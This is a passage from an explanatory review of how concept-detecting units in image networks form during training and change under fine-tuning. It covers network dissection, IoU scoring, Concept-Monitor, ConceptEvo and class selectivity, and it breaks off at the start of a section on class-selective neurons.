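# How concept-detecting units form during training and change under fine-tuning

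## What does it mean for a unit to detect a concept, and how is it followed through training?

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced network dissection, a method for labelling the individual units of an image-recognition network. The researchers fed a trained network tens of thousands of images in which cars, dogs, roads and so on were already outlined and labelled, and checked which outlines each unit's activity matched best. A unit that matches dogs best gets the label "dog". Since the method needs only a set of weights, researchers can run it on copies of the network saved during training to see when such detectors appear, and during retraining on other images to see what happens to them.

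### Networks, units and training

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers and outputs a score for each class, e.g. "kitchen" or "coast". A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small blocks of numbers (weights) that slide across the layer's input. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the input values underneath them and adds up the products. A high sum means that this spot resembles the pattern stored in the filter. The sums from all positions form the filter's activation map, a coarse grid that shows where in the image the pattern appears and how strongly. A *unit* is one such filter with its map. Some papers call it a neuron or a channel.

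Filters in the first layer work directly on pixels. Each later layer works on the maps of the layer below it, so its filters can combine simple patterns into more complicated ones. AlexNet, the network in the original tracking experiments, has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 units. Three further layers turn the output of conv5 into class scores. Bau and colleagues found that colours and textures dominate conv1 and conv2, while more detectors for objects and their parts emerge in conv5. They tracked the units in conv5.

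The weights start as random numbers. In each *iteration*, the network classifies a batch of images (256 in these experiments), and the training algorithm compares the network's scores with the correct answers and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The baseline AlexNet went through 300,000 iterations, which is about 77 million image presentations, or 32 passes through its training set. A *checkpoint*, or snapshot, is a saved copy of all the weights after a given iteration.

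*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained network on a new dataset or task. If the new dataset has different classes, the final layer must be replaced, but the layers below it start from the old weights. People fine-tune because it usually takes far fewer iterations than training from random weights.

The training images came from two datasets, ImageNet and Places. ImageNet has 1.2 million images in 1,000 object classes. Places contains images of scenes, and the experiments used two subsets of it, Places205 (2.4 million images in 205 classes) and Places365 (1.6 million images in 365 classes). The experiment that tracked a network trained from scratch used Places205, while the fine-tuning experiments fine-tuned networks in both directions between ImageNet and Places365.

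Both datasets give each whole image one label. An image in the class "runway" may well contain an airplane, but the training data doesn't record its presence or location. Units that detect airplanes still form. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports one in VGG-16, a larger network trained on Places365, although "airplane" is not among the 365 classes.

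### Broden, the probe dataset

Finding such units requires images with labels for the things inside them. Bau and colleagues combined five existing datasets into Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled") for this purpose. Broden is a *probe dataset*, which means its images are used only to find out what units respond to, not to train the network. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of the field, gives Broden's size as 63,305 images. Its concepts fall into six kinds.

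| Kind of concept | Classes | Average images per class | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE |
| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE, Pascal-Context |
| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE, Pascal-Part |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Generated automatically |

Bau and colleagues report 1,197 classes in total, but the rows add up to 1,376, probably because some words occur under more than one kind. Most labels outline a region pixel by pixel, while scene and texture labels cover the whole image.

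Broden merges the labels of its five sources so that each class corresponds to one English word, and it keeps only classes with at least ten images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" is labeled "cat" and "leg" in Broden, and also "black" if the cat is black. A unit that responds to the legs of black cats could therefore be given any of these three names, and the scoring determines which.

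### Scoring a unit

The experimenter runs every Broden image through the network with the weights frozen and collects the unit's activation map for each image. The next thing to settle is how high an activation must be to count. Units differ in scale, so one fixed limit for all of them would not do. Instead each unit $k$ gets its own threshold $T_k$, set so that only the top 0.5% of its activations, over all positions in all images, lie above it:

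$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

The 0.5% threshold affects the kind of label a unit gets. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) tested values from 0.25% to 4%. Looser thresholds matched more units to general concepts such as colours and textures. For example, a unit sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses were both labelled "brown" once enough of their weaker activations counted. Thresholds tighter than 0.5% missed some objects.

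An activation map is much coarser than the image. The method therefore enlarges it to the size of the label outlines by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid points smoothly, and marks every pixel that reaches $T_k$. The marked pixels in image $x$ are the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$. Write $L_c(x)$ for the pixels in the same image that carry the label $c$. The score of unit $k$ for concept $c$ is then the intersection over union, or IoU:

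$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels in both the mask and the labelled area, and the denominator counts those in at least one of them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which compares several ways of checking such labels, expresses the same fraction as the probability of "concept and active" divided by the probability of "concept or active". It is also called the Jaccard index. The IoU is 1 when the mask and the labelled area match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap.

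Both sums run over the whole dataset before the division, so each pair of unit and concept has a single score. The sums leave out images that have no labels of the same kind as $c$. Otherwise, a dog unit's score would drop when it responded to a dog in an image with only a texture label, because nobody had outlined the dog.

A unit counts as a detector for $c$ if its IoU exceeds 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained, noting that even the best units on display reach an IoU of only about 0.3. Bau and colleagues defend it on the grounds that other thresholds change how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. This defence is reasonable for comparing networks, but it helps less when following one unit through training, because the exact threshold determines the checkpoint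 at which the unit starts to count as a detector. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still uses the 0.04 threshold.

A low IoU can go with quite good detection, though. The airplane unit in VGG-16 has an IoU of 0.09, and yet a simple threshold on its peak activation told ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other object classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The unit needs to fire only somewhere on the airplane to be useful for this, whereas IoU demands that it cover the airplane. (The 2020 scoring differs somewhat from the original. It keeps the top 1% of activations, takes its outlines from a segmentation model, i.e. a second network that outlines things automatically, and covers 1,825 concepts. IoU values from the two versions are not directly comparable.)

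Many units pass the cut-off for more than one concept, but the method keeps only the concept with the highest IoU, the unit's *top label*. Bau and colleagues summarize a layer by its number of *unique detectors*, which is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector in it. This can be much smaller than the number of detectors. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted 81 object detectors for 40 different objects in an AlexNet trained on Places, and 49 for 21 objects in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, with dogs the most frequent. A ResNet, a much deeper network, had 858 object detectors for 75 objects after training on ImageNet. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, so this count is hard to reconcile with a further claim in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, that even in ResNet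 only a small fraction of units pass the 0.04 cut-off.

In this literature, saying that a unit "detects" a concept means only that its strongest activations overlap the areas labelled with that concept with an IoU above 0.04, and more than they overlap the areas labelled with any other concept. This doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the unit, which Bau, Zhu and colleagues investigated in 2020 by switching units off. A unit without a label may still respond to something specific. Zhou and colleagues list some cases that the scoring misses: a concept that is absent from Broden, such as the corner of a room; a concept finer than Broden's classes, such as the leg of a wooden stool, which would score badly as "chair"; and a concept that several units represent jointly. When a unit loses its label between two checkpoints, it may have moved to something that isn't labelled in Broden.

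### Following one unit through training

Training changes the filters' weights but not their order. Unit 74 of conv5 has the same position and the same connections to the layers below and above at iteration 2,000 as at iteration 200,000. A researcher can therefore score unit 74 at successive checkpoints and read the resulting labels as its history. Units also keep their numbers during fine-tuning, because it starts from the trained weights. However, unit 74 in one network has no particular relation to unit 74 in another that started from different random weights, so when Bau and colleagues trained the same AlexNet three more times from new random weights, they compared only the totals.

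A unit's index identifies only its position in the network, which stays the same throughout training. The activations of a conv5 unit depend on its own filter and on every filter in conv1 to conv4, all of which change during training. A unit's label could therefore change mainly because the earlier layers had changed.

An invented example shows how a unit's label can change between checkpoints. Suppose the probe images contain two million pixels in total. The unit's mask covers the top 0.5%, or 10,000 pixels, and stays this size at every checkpoint because the scoring recalculates the threshold each time. The label "road" covers 40,000 pixels and "car" covers 8,000. The union of the mask and a label is the sum of their areas minus the overlap, since adding the areas counts the shared pixels twice.

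| Checkpoint (invented) | Concept | Overlap | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | road | 2,200 | 10,000 + 40,000 − 2,200 = 47,800 | 0.046 |
| Early | car | 500 | 10,000 + 8,000 − 500 = 17,500 | 0.029 |
| Later | road | 1,600 | 10,000 + 40,000 − 1,600 = 48,400 | 0.033 |
| Later | car | 900 | 10,000 + 8,000 − 900 = 17,100 | 0.053 |

At the early checkpoint only "road" passes 0.04, so the unit counts as a road detector. At the later checkpoint only "car" passes, so the top label switches from road to car. Zhou and colleagues saw the same switch in one of the real units they followed, and another went from road to airplane.

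At the later checkpoint the mask still has more pixels on roads (1,600) than on cars (900). The unit is labelled "car" because cars cover less of the images, so the same overlap gives a higher IoU. The overlaps can also be compared with chance. A mask of 10,000 pixels scattered at random would hit about 200 pixels of road and 40 of car. The early overlaps are 11 times chance for road and 12.5 times chance for car, and the later ones are 8 times and 22.5 times. By that measure the unit matched cars slightly better even while its label was "road". The same activations therefore give road throughout by raw overlap, car throughout by comparison with chance, and a switch from road to car by IoU. By all three measures, the unit moved towards cars.

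IoU also cannot exceed the smaller of the two areas divided by the larger, so this unit could reach at most 0.8 for "car" and 0.25 for "road", even if its entire mask were on roads. To pass 0.04, a concept must cover between one twenty-fifth of the mask's area and twenty-five times that area. This limit probably helps explain why looser thresholds turned horse and painting units into "brown" ones, because a larger mask raises the maximum IoU for concepts that fill much of the image.

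A unit's label can switch abruptly even when its overlap with each concept changes gradually. If the overlaps in the example changed at a steady rate, "road" would score 0.0395 and "car" 0.0405 halfway between the two checkpoints. The unit's label would then depend on a few dozen pixels, and the scoring itself has errors.

One remedy is to record more than the winner. Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, follow numbered units through the training of a ResNet-18 on Places365, and treat IoU as one of several scores that could supply the labels. In addition to its top label, each unit $n$ gets a position

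$$u_n = \sum_i \lambda_i^n f(w_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th concept word, $f(w_i)$ is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to that word, and the weights $\lambda_i^n$ add up to 1 and grow with the unit's score for the concept. A unit on its way from road to car would drift from one region to the other in such a map, with no single moment of switching. How far it appears to drift depends on the language model and on a setting that fixes how strongly the best concept outweighs the rest, so the map has its own arbitrary choices.

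### Where the tracking experiments appeared

The original experiments came out in three stages. Bau and colleagues presented the first paper in 2017 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. They counted the detectors in conv5 at successive checkpoints of a training run that they extended to 2.4 million iterations, well past the baseline's 300,000. The paper does not follow individual units through training or cover fine-tuning.

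Zhou, Bau and Torralba plotted the IoU of two units over training in a short paper the same year, for a workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference. They also plotted four more units over fine-tuning, two from ImageNet to Places365 and two from Places365 to ImageNet.

Zhou and colleagues published the longer journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in September 2019, after a 2017 preprint. It follows six units through training from scratch, reports how many of the 256 conv5 units kept their concept during fine-tuning, and sorts the changes by how the old and new concepts resemble each other. The three papers have the same first two authors, Bau and Zhou, and use the same architecture and scoring. Large parts of their results also overlap, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

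## When do concept detectors appear, and do simple concepts come first?

In the original AlexNet run, detectors for objects and object parts began to appear in conv5 after about 10,000 iterations, or about 3% of the baseline's 300,000. At 256 images per iteration, that is slightly more than one pass through the 2.4 million images of Places205. Researchers disagree about what the units do before then, including whether they first detect simple concepts such as textures.

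### The AlexNet timeline

Zhou and colleagues scored conv5 at a series of checkpoints and plotted the number of unique detectors for each of Broden's six kinds of concept, along with the network's accuracy on held-out images. They followed the run to 3,000,000 iterations, which is ten times the baseline's length and 320 passes through the dataset. In their workshop paper, the plot has a logarithmic time axis, so the first 10,000 iterations take up more than half of its width. This makes object detectors seem to emerge late, although nearly all of the training came after they emerged.

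Some units settled on a concept even earlier. Unit 138 detected "mountain snowy" by iteration 2,446, about a quarter of the way through the first pass. The figure of 10,000 is for objects and parts, whereas "mountain snowy" is probably one of Broden's scene labels, so the two results are consistent. Places205 also has a class for snowy mountains, so such a unit is directly useful for predicting the training labels.

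Bau and colleagues' project page also shows a unit 138 from conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205, but labels it a head detector. That network probably came from a different training run, and unit numbers don't correspond between runs. If it came from the same run, unit 138's label must have changed again after settling so early.

Units 74 and 108 did switch concepts. Both detected roads first, but unit 74 later became a car detector and unit 108 an airplane detector. Zhou and colleagues show histories for only six of the layer's 256 units and don't count the switches across the whole layer, so it is unclear how common they were.

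Zhou and colleagues trained the same AlexNet three more times to see how much the results depend on the random starting weights. All three networks ranked the correct class first for about 50.0% of the validation images and ended with similar numbers of unique and total detectors. This comparison covers only the finished networks, so it doesn't show whether object detectors also started to appear at 10,000 iterations in the repeats, or whether any units in them changed from detecting roads to detecting cars.

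Changes to the training method had a larger effect. A network trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, ended with more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, at nearly the same accuracy (49.2%). Another network used batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations using the average and spread of the current batch. It had far fewer detectors, though its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5%). The mix of simple and complex concepts can therefore change a lot while accuracy barely changes.

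### What the original authors claimed about the order

Zhou and colleagues found no evidence that units switch from detecting one kind of concept to detecting another during training. In particular, conv5 units did not become texture or material detectors before they became object or part detectors. The workshop paper makes the same claim about the same run.

On the project page, Bau and colleagues seem to contradict this by giving road and car as examples of a move from "low-level patterns or visually simple concepts" to more complex ones.

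Both statements can be true of units 74 and 108, because Broden classes both roads and cars as objects. A switch from road to car stays within one category, even though a road is visually simpler than a car. A road is a large surface with little shape of its own, so a unit could detect it by colour and texture alone. The same is true of water, the most frequent label among the object detectors of the Places AlexNet in the workshop paper. Broden's categories mostly follow the datasets its labels came from, so they are a poor measure of how simple a concept is. The published histories support "visually simple concepts" but not "low-level patterns".

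### Concept-Monitor

Khan and colleagues, who built the tool Concept-Monitor, came to a different conclusion with their ResNet-18. They report that all units start with low-level features like lines, patterns and textures, and that more complex features follow.

Khan and colleagues' study starts with a labelling method, which gives each unit a score for every word on a list. They call this method, rather than a unit, a "concept detector". They mostly used CLIP-Dissect, which relies on CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that turn an image and a matching caption into similar lists of numbers. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) explains that CLIP-Dissect first uses these networks to compute how well every word fits every probe image. It then takes the images that activate a unit most and looks for the word whose fit to those images best matches the unit's activations. This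 requires no outlines or labelled images, but the label depends on which images activate the unit, not on where in the image the unit fires.

The scores then determine the unit's place on the map described in the previous section, where each unit's position is a weighted average of the positions of all the words. The weight of word $i$ for unit $n$ is

$$\lambda_i^n = \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}_i^n/T}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}_j^n/T}}$$

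where $\mathrm{sim}_i^n$ is the unit's score for the word and $T$, the temperature, determines how strongly the best word dominates. Khan and colleagues set $T$ to 0.01. They also marked the positions of a few words, called anchors, to make it visible whether a unit moves towards "texture" or "stairs", say.

Finally, Concept-Monitor computes a single number for the whole layer, the anchor distance:

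$$d_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i=1}^{|A|} \min_j \lVert u_j - f(a_i) \rVert_2$$

Here $a_i$ is an anchor word, $f(a_i)$ is its position, $u_j$ is the position of unit $j$, and $|A|$ is the number of anchors. The anchors are usually all of Broden's labels. The formula averages the distance from each anchor to its nearest unit, so a low value means most concepts have a unit nearby.

Khan and colleagues trained a network for 40 epochs (passes through the training images) on 1,000 images from each of the 365 classes of Places365, and they show it after 1, 11 and 40 epochs. After the first epoch, the units in the last block of layers (layer 4) lay close together near the "texture" anchor. None of the labelled units had an object or scene label, and unit 168, one of three that the researchers followed individually, was labelled "zigzagged". Object and scene labels appeared later. The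 units spread out mostly early in training, and units 114 and 168 kept their positions and concepts for the last 30 epochs. (Class selectivity also peaks early; see the next section.) Layers 2 and 3 kept more texture and colour units than layer 4.

For comparison, they trained the network with a learning rate (the size of each weight change) that was far too high. It reached only 3% accuracy, against 47.5% for the good run. Its units never spread out much, with an anchor distance of 0.47 against 0.38 for the good run. Standard ResNet-18 runs in another of their experiments averaged 0.39 and varied by only about 0.007, so the 0.09 gap between the good and bad runs is much larger than the variation between standard runs.

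The early cluster on the map is weak evidence for a texture stage, because units that match nothing well end up in one place on the map even if they have nothing in common. Suppose that a unit's best word leads by 0.05 and the other 1,196 Broden labels tie. With $T = 0.01$, the best word gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5 + 1196)$, or about 11%. The other words share the remaining 89%, which puts the unit near the average of all words, whichever word is best. With a lead of 0.1, the best word's weight would be 95%. The labels and the activating images are better evidence, but the chart of labelled units leaves out every unit below the method's cut-off. Even at the end of training, only about 106 of the 512 units in layer 4 passed it, so the claim about "all neurons" goes further than the evidence.

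The anchor distance has similar problems. It depends on $T$, and Khan and colleagues chose $T = 0.01$ partly because the distance varies most over training at this value. At $T = 0.5$ it hardly changes. A lower distance also doesn't mean more labelled units. When they added the distance to the training objective to reduce it, the number of labelled units rose from 106 to 148 in ResNet-18 but fell from 544 to 361 in the larger ResNet-50.

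In the appendix they repeat the analysis with two other labelling methods, network dissection and MILAN, which writes a short description of each unit. They take the results as confirmation, but the figures follow only units 114, 168 and 373 on the map. These units start together and move apart, as they did with CLIP-Dissect. If the temperature was the same, network dissection would produce this pattern with or without a texture stage, because a unit that just reaches an IoU of 0.04 for one concept and zero for the rest would put only about 4% of its weight on that concept.

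The two methods also label unit 373 differently. At the end of training, CLIP-Dissect gives it a textural label, while network dissection labels it "amphitheatre" and places it away from the "texture" anchor. If a fully trained unit's label can depend on the method this much, whether an early layer seems to consist of texture units could depend on it too.

### ConceptEvo

Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, did without a list of words. Their tool, ConceptEvo, compares units by the images that activate them, in four steps:

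1. Take a fully trained network as the base, and collect the ten images that activate each of its units most. They used a random 10% of ImageNet, about 120,000 images.
2. Give each unit a position, here a list of 30 numbers. Adjust the positions so that units that share many of their ten images end up close together and randomly paired units end up further apart.
3. Give each image a position too, such that the average position of a unit's ten images comes close to the unit's own position.
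4. To place a unit from another checkpoint or another network, find its own ten images and average their positions.

The last step amounts to

$$v_n = \frac{1}{|X_n|}\sum_{x \in X_n} v_x$$

where $X_n$ is the set of unit $n$'s images and $v_x$ the position of image $x$. A unit that responds to car wheels should land near the base network's wheel units, regardless of its number, its layer or the epoch. One weakness is that some images are in no base unit's top ten. Park and colleagues estimate the positions of these images indirectly, from the units that they activate.

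To check the map, Park and colleagues recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant completed nine tasks. Each task showed six units as sets of image patches, five from one group and one random intruder, and participants selected the units they thought belonged together. Park and colleagues measured how well these selections matched the groups by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC was 0.90 for groups from the base network and 0.86 for groups that mixed networks and epochs.

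The participants also described each group in a few words. Descriptions of the same group had an automatically measured similarity of 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.28 for descriptions in general and 0.455 for groups the researchers picked by hand. People can evidently see what most groups have in common. This validates the comparison of units across epochs, but it doesn't show the order in which units learn concepts.

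Park and colleagues give examples of the order in which a unit comes to detect different concepts. In InceptionV3, one unit responded first to dark backgrounds, then to circles with a dark eye, and finally to heads with a dark eye. In VGG16, another unit switched from orange circles to hands. These look like transitions from simple patterns to parts, which Zhou and colleagues did not find in AlexNet. However, Park and colleagues selected units that matter for particular classes and did not count how many units followed such a path.

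They did test whether the changes matter to the network. Let $Z(x)$ be the layer's activations for image $x$ at the earlier epoch, and $\Delta Z(x)$ the change in one unit's activations up to the later epoch, with zeros for all other units. The importance of the change for class $c$ is the share of the class's images $X_c$ for which a small step in this direction raises the class score $h_c$:

$$I = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : \nabla h_c(Z(x)) \cdot \Delta Z(x) > 0\}|}{|X_c|}$$

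For the class "bow tie", the change from orange circles to hands scored 0.92. This makes sense because more than 70% of the bow tie images show a person wearing one. The researchers then ranked the units of each layer by importance, divided them into quarters and reset one quarter at a time to its earlier activations. Accuracy fell most when they reset the most important quarter and sometimes rose when they reset the least important one. So some of these changes contribute to the network's predictions, while others may reduce accuracy for particular classes.

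ConceptEvo also supports the claim that units spread out early. Park and colleagues measured the spread by differential entropy, which is higher when the units cover more of the map. In a well-trained VGG16, the entropy was 1.10 at epoch 0, 1.90 at epoch 5, 2.06 at epoch 21 and 2.09 at epoch 207. About four-fifths of the increase had occurred by epoch 5.

With a learning rate five times higher, VGG16 units spread out across concepts at first and then collapsed. The entropy fell from 1.89 at epoch 3 to −1.80 at epoch 13 and did not recover, and almost all units in the last convolutional layer came to respond to image backgrounds. An InceptionV3 with too high a learning rate lost some of its spread of concepts but regained it. Its entropy fell from 1.82 to 1.32 by epoch 70, when accuracy was at its lowest, but was back at 1.80 by epoch 100, and accuracy recovered too.

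Park and colleagues also claim that concepts change more slowly in overfitted networks, which fit the training images much better than new ones, but the claim has little support beyond VGG16. They compared how far units moved on the map while training accuracy rose by similar amounts. In VGG16, units in the overfitted version moved 39% less as accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%. In ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, the difference was less than 1% as accuracy rose from 25% to 50% and about 5% in the next stage.

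### Why the studies might disagree

Differences in architecture may contribute, but they are probably not the main reason. ResNet-18 is deeper than AlexNet and uses batch normalization, which the baseline AlexNet lacked. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalization makes it easy for training to spread concepts across several units. They compare it to a random rotation that mixed the conv5 units, which reduced the number of unique detectors by 80% even though the layer held the same information. This would explain why units have fewer labels, but not why they would go through a texture stage. Also, the orange-circle unit came from VGG16, which, like AlexNet, is a plain stack of convolutional layers.

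The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is a better candidate. Because of it, a unit could respond to textures for thousands of iterations without ever counting as a texture detector. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* shows examples of detectors that score below 0.04 and in many cases still pick out a single concept. (Those detectors combine several units and come from finished networks, so they are only indirect evidence about early AlexNet units.)

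A rough estimate shows how strict the cut-off is for textures. Broden has 47 texture classes with an average of 140 images each, or about 6,600 images if each has one texture label, and the labels cover whole images. A unit's mask covers 0.5% of all pixels, so if the unit fires as often on texture images as on others, its mask there has the area of 33 images. To count as a detector for "zigzagged", the unit needs a mask that overlaps zigzagged images by the area of 6.7 images, which is about a fifth of the mask there and more than nine times the overlap expected by chance. A unit whose mask on texture images was split equally among lined, striped, banded, grooved and zigzagged images would narrowly miss the cut-off for all five and have no label, even though it clearly responds to lines. It could pass if it fired mainly on texture images, because its mask there would be larger.

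The activation threshold works in the same direction. Thresholds looser than 0.5% give more units colour and texture labels, as the previous section described. Zhou and colleagues scored the training run at 0.5% and don't report early checkpoints at a looser threshold. Their plot also counts unique detectors, so if a hundred units had all detected "zigzagged" at iteration 2,000, they would have added only one to the texture curve.

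CLIP-Dissect may err the other way, because it assigns every unit the best-matching word, however poor the match. Khan and colleagues show these words for the units they follow. A weakly trained unit may get a texture word only because strong repeating patterns activate almost any filter.

Network dissection also often mislabels texture units. Zhou and colleagues asked human raters whether the labels of AlexNet units described the image patches that activated them. In conv5, labels for object units got 75% positive votes, while labels for texture units got only 39%. Descriptions that people had written for the texture units got 96%, so the units were recognisable and the automatic labels were wrong. The dispute is therefore about texture labels, which network dissection gets wrong most often in this layer.

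The two studies also covered different points in training. Khan and colleagues used batches of 256 as well, so one epoch of their 365,000 images took about 1,400 iterations.

| Network | Event | Iterations | Passes through its training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | First checkpoint shown: textures and patterns | 1,400 | 1 |
| AlexNet | Unit 138 detects snowy mountains | 2,446 | 0.26 |
| AlexNet | Object and part detectors begin to appear | 10,000 | 1.07 |
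| ResNet-18 | Second checkpoint shown: more complex concepts | 15,700 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 | End of training | 57,000 | 40 |
| AlexNet | End of baseline training | 300,000 | 32 |

Iterations aren't fully comparable between the networks because their architectures and training settings differ. Still, neither study found object detectors at 1,400 iterations, and both found them by about 16,000. AlexNet's first object detectors appeared between the first and second ResNet-18 checkpoints, well after the first. Khan and colleagues describe the units before object detectors appear as texture units, whereas Zhou and colleagues see no texture stage.

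The cut-off and the labelling method probably explain most of the disagreement. Units in the last layers may well respond to simple patterns early in training, but too loosely for network dissection to label most of them as texture detectors. Running both labelling methods on the same early checkpoints would test this.

Such a test should include the untrained network, since simple responses may not require learning at all. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They then removed some of its weights, reset the rest to their random starting values, and repeated the cycle several times. The number of labelled units rose from round to round, and some units got colour labels although no remaining weight had a trained value. Training still had some influence, because it had determined which weights to remove. If nearly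 random filters can already respond to colours, units that seem to start with simple features may not have learned them first.

### Evidence from other networks

Several newer studies offer evidence about the order of learning, though none repeats the AlexNet experiment. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares two versions of ResNet-50. The more extensively trained version had more units for higher-level concepts such as "animal" and fewer for lower-level ones such as "animal parts". This is consistent with units shifting towards the classes of the training set, but both networks were already finished, so the comparison can't show that any single unit shifted.

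*IRIS* (2026) measures orientation selectivity, i.e. how strongly a unit prefers edges at one angle, at successive checkpoints of a vision transformer. This type of network divides an image into patches and lets them exchange information at every layer, instead of sliding filters over the image. The early layers are the most selective, and they became so very early in training. The middle layers had more selective units than those of an untrained network. The deep layers gradually lost selectivity, which *IRIS* interprets as trading orientation for semantic content. Deep units therefore began training more sensitive to a simple feature than they ended it, which is the closest parallel to Concept-Monitor's claim about layer 4. This result also fits the idea that some of this sensitivity exists before training.

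*IRIS* connects its result to earlier reports that a network's early layers reach their final state first. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order, with deeper layers of vision transformers stabilising earlier and more strongly than shallow ones. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large set, at each layer and checkpoint, and matched features by whether the same images activated them. Features also moved between layers, mostly early in training and more often towards shallower layers than deeper ones.

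The two results needn't conflict. *IRIS* measured one predefined property of units, whereas Järve and colleagues matched whatever features the autoencoders found, some of which have no simple name. Järve and colleagues also used only the activations of the class token, a slot in the transformer that collects information about the whole image. In shallow layers this slot may not have collected much yet, which could make its features less stable. Their result also concerns when features stop changing, and a feature that settles early can be simple or complex.

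### How far the order depends on the training data

Some training tasks never produce many detectors for complex concepts, so networks don't always progress from simple concepts to complex ones. Zhou and colleagues dissected AlexNets trained on tasks that need no human labels, such as adding colour to grey images. These networks ended up with many texture detectors and few object detectors.

Khan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with small distortions designed to cause errors. This network ended with 30 colour units, compared with 2 in a normally trained network. The two networks had similar concepts early on and diverged after epoch 5. When Khan and colleagues fine-tuned a network on medical images, its units shifted from detecting objects towards detecting textures.

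*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) varies how well texture predicts the correct answer. The artificial images combined four shapes with four textures. The correct answer was always the shape, but the texture often matched it during training. A small convolutional network trained normally was right on 89.4% of images with a matching texture and only 5.6% of those with a conflicting one. When training began with random, uninformative textures, accuracy on conflicting images rose to 81.2%. A small vision transformer also relied on texture after normal training, with 3.8% accuracy on conflicting images. So a network's early reliance on texture depends at least partly on how well texture predicts the answer at that time.

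Networks trained on ordinary photographs can rely on texture throughout training. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) measures shape bias, the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when shape and texture point to different classes. A standard ResNet-50 stayed at about 0.43 on average for the whole of training. Other networks trained on images altered to imitate how human vision develops from infancy, with each epoch representing two months. These networks had a strong shape bias by a simulated age of about 20 months (epoch 10). The bias was weaker when the developmental stages were shuffled.

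These two studies measured the networks' outputs, not individual units. They still suggest caution in interpreting a unit's object label, because a unit whose label changes from "zigzagged" to "dog" can still respond mainly to fur.

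## Why do selective units form, and does learning depend on them?

A label such as "dog" describes what activates a unit, but not why training produced the unit or whether the network would do worse without it. Researchers have studied these questions by switching off units in trained networks and by changing the training so that selective units can't form. Many of these experiments measure class selectivity, which is easier to compute than IoU because it doesn't require images with the concepts outlined.

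### The class selectivity index

Class selectivity is how strongly a unit prefers one training class to the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted the measure from neuroscience. They averaged a unit's activation map into one number per image, and then averaged these numbers over all test images of each class. If $\mu_{max}$ is the highest class average and $\mu_{-max}$ is the mean for all the other classes, the index is

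$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

It is 0 if the unit's average response is the same for every class, and 1 if the unit responds to only one class.

For example, suppose a network has ten classes, four of which are vehicles. Unit A averages 3.0 on school buses and 0.2 on each of the other nine classes, so its index is (3.0 − 0.2) / (3.0 + 0.2) = 0.875. Unit B responds to wheels. It averages 3.0 on school buses; 2.8, 2.6 and 2.4 on the other three vehicles; and 0.2 on each of the remaining six classes. Its mean over the nine classes other than school buses is 1.0, so its index is (3.0 − 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.5.

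Unit B could still be an excellent wheel detector by IoU, which depends on where in the image the top 0.5% of the unit's activations fall and can be measured for concepts that aren't training classes. Class selectivity uses all of a unit's activations, ignores their location, and covers only the training classes.

When there are many classes, a unit that the index rates as "class-selective" may also prefer a large group of them. On ImageNet, a unit that averaged 3.0 on each of 100 dog breeds and 0.2 on the other 900 classes would score 0.73. Morcos and colleagues point out a different weakness: a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. They repeated their experiments with mutual information, which captures such information, and got similar results.

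### Selectivity peaks in the first epoch

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) trained ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 90 epochs, each from different random weights. After each epoch, they computed the index of every unit on the 50,000 validation images. A ResNet-50 has an initial convolutional layer followed by four groups of layers, which they call modules 4 to 7.

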